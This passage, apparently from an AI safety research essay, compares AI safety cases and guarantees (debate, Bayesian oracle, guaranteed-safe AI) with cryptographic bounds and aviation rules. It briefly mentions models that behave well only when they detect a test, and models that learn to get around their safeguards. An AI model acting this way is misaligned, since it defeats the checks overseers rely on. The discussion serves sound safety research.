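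The most detailed criticism comes from Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) at the University of York, who argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and revise it until they retire the system. AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, and often argue that a finished model is safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

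They also object to missing arguments. One published example bases the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form people fill in to justify a decision they have already made. They find a similar worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

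Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but earlier work addresses part of the criticism. AISI defines a safety case to cover training as well as deployment, and expects it to include evidence about the company that builds the system. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues begins with a claim about training and includes retraining during use, but it barely addresses decisions made before training, such as what data to leave out.

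It is harder to decide which hazards count. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, defined as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that threshold, and who should decide. A developer can't calculate the probability of failure until someone has settled this.

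Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. They would rather have developers remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. They acknowledge that even a tiny probability of existential catastrophe, multiplied by an apparently infinite harm, gives an infinite risk. They respond with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets developers stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm really is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so someone still has to put finite values on the harm and on how much each precaution reduces its probability before the principle can be applied.

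### Five guarantees compared

Some cryptographers already publish most of what the eight criteria ask for. AES-GCM is a common method of encrypting and authenticating internet traffic with AES. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft from an internet research group, give this bound on an attacker's advantage in telling the encrypted data from random data:

advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² / 2^129,

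where q is the number of messages encrypted under one key and s is their total length in 128-bit blocks. For an advantage of at most 2^(−50) and messages of up to 128 blocks, the limit is 2^32.5 messages, or about six billion. With a 128-bit key, the attacker must also be limited to 2^78 AES operations on its own computers. The draft has separate limits for systems with many keys, and it advises developers to leave room for the bounds to change.

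In the table, the certificate is a proof that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. The Bayesian oracle is the guardrail by Bengio and colleagues, with the bound that holds from the first observation.

| What to state | AES-GCM | Image certificate | Guaranteed-safe AI framework | Prover-estimator debate | Bayesian oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and period | 2^(−50) for 2^32.5 messages | No failures, for one image | Left to society, no period | Below 5ε, averaged over questions | δ, for all time |
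| Resources | Attacker's computing and forgery attempts | Any attacker | Depends on the verifier | Bob's size, but not Alice's | Enough to weigh every theory |
| Constants | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit for some verifiers | Hidden in Bob's size | Depend on the true theory's initial probability |
| What engineers can change | Messages per key | Network and distance r | World model and controller | Rounds, subclaims and training | Caution (α) |
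| Loss in the proof | Explicit | Some images undecided | Unknown world-model error | Factor of s^(d+1) | Overestimated risks |
| Chosen failures | Covered | Covered within r | Covered if the model allows for them | Limited only on average | Covered if the calculation is exact |
| Main assumption to test | AES resembles a random permutation | Verifier's arithmetic is right | World model is accurate | Arguments are stable, the judge is right | True theory is on the list |
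| Margin or replacement | New keys, then a new cipher | Verify a new network | Backup controller | Retraining | Block more actions |

A full column doesn't make a guarantee useful for every purpose. The image certificate does well mainly because its claim is so limited. The oracle's δ is the chance that its risk estimate is ever too low, and someone still has to choose how much estimated risk to accept. Much of the guaranteed-safe AI column lacks specific values because the framework describes a family of possible systems, and the developer of a particular system would have to supply them.

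The gaps also differ in how hard they are to fill. A mathematician could probably work out the hidden constant in Bob's size from the existing proof. Finding out how many important questions have stable arguments will take experiments. Nobody knows how to bound the rate at which human judges share the same mistaken belief, so this gap deserves more effort than the constant.

Replacement is also easier to plan in cryptography. NIST invited comments until July 2026 on a wider version of GCM, while the current version remains in use. NIST compares the possible designs partly by how much data each could protect under one key for a given security target, so engineers will know what they gain by switching.

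### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Cryptographers who doubt a scheme's security can often lengthen its key, which puts little burden on the user and never helps an attacker. AI developers know of no comparable adjustment. More training may make a model more reliable, but the model itself may be the attacker, and training may also make it better at finding ways around its safeguards.

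Repeating a debate is the closest equivalent to using a longer cryptographic key. In the example with 99 papers, doubling the number of debates from 4,714 to 9,428 would reduce the chance of missing a wrong answer from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But no number of debates would correct a judge's false belief.

AI safety also has no assumption that people have tested for decades. An assumption about an AI system may concern one model that its developer will replace within months. HAWK's hardness estimate failed after years of expert review, which is a reason to be even more cautious about assumptions that only a few people have tested for a few months.

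Cryptographers can usually agree on whether an attack has succeeded, such as whether an adversary has forged a message. But people disagree about what counts as harm, so two careful assessors could read the same conversations with a chatbot and report different failure rates.

The comparison with cryptography is too pessimistic about AI in one respect. Nobody can take back an encrypted message that an eavesdropper has recorded, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, retrain it or switch it off. A fairly weak bound may be enough if failures do little harm and people notice them quickly.

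For a hidden fault that could contribute to a serious aircraft failure, the FAA accepts a design in which the fault's rate multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed is at most 1/1,000. A fault that occurs once in a million hours would need a check at least every 1,000 hours. An AI developer could set a similar rule, but the checks would have to find the fault reliably. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass every check. Correction also comes too late if one failure causes irreversible harm. And a company that has published a model's parameters can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

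### When an asymptotic proof is enough

The best argument for asymptotic proofs is that they can expose a bad design before anyone builds it. If a training method rewards dishonesty even with unlimited data and computing power, adding more of either won't fix it. Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent that is optimal in every environment would eventually destroy or incapacitate itself, and they did not have to build one to show this.

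These proofs also show researchers what to measure. The work on debate identified stability as a quantity that determines whether honest arguments can win, and researchers can estimate it on real questions long before they have a bound good enough for a safety case. A theorem about a training method may also still apply after a developer replaces a model, when a numerical bound for the old model no longer does.

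Aviation offers a partial precedent. The FAA requires designers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. The first requirement contains no probability, but it rules out a whole class of bad designs. An asymptotic proof can serve a similar purpose, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the failure rate.

An asymptotic proof is therefore enough to decide which methods to study, or to reject a method that can't work. Combined with monitoring, it may also be enough for a system whose failures are visible, reversible and minor, because the developer can measure the error rate in use. The developer still needs to be confident that the system isn't behaving well only while the stakes are low.

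Concrete numbers are necessary when one failure could cause serious harm, when failures may be deliberate, or when a regulator has set a limit on risk. Ordinary engineering decisions also require them. A company that wants a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer by debate has to know whether to run dozens of debates or millions.
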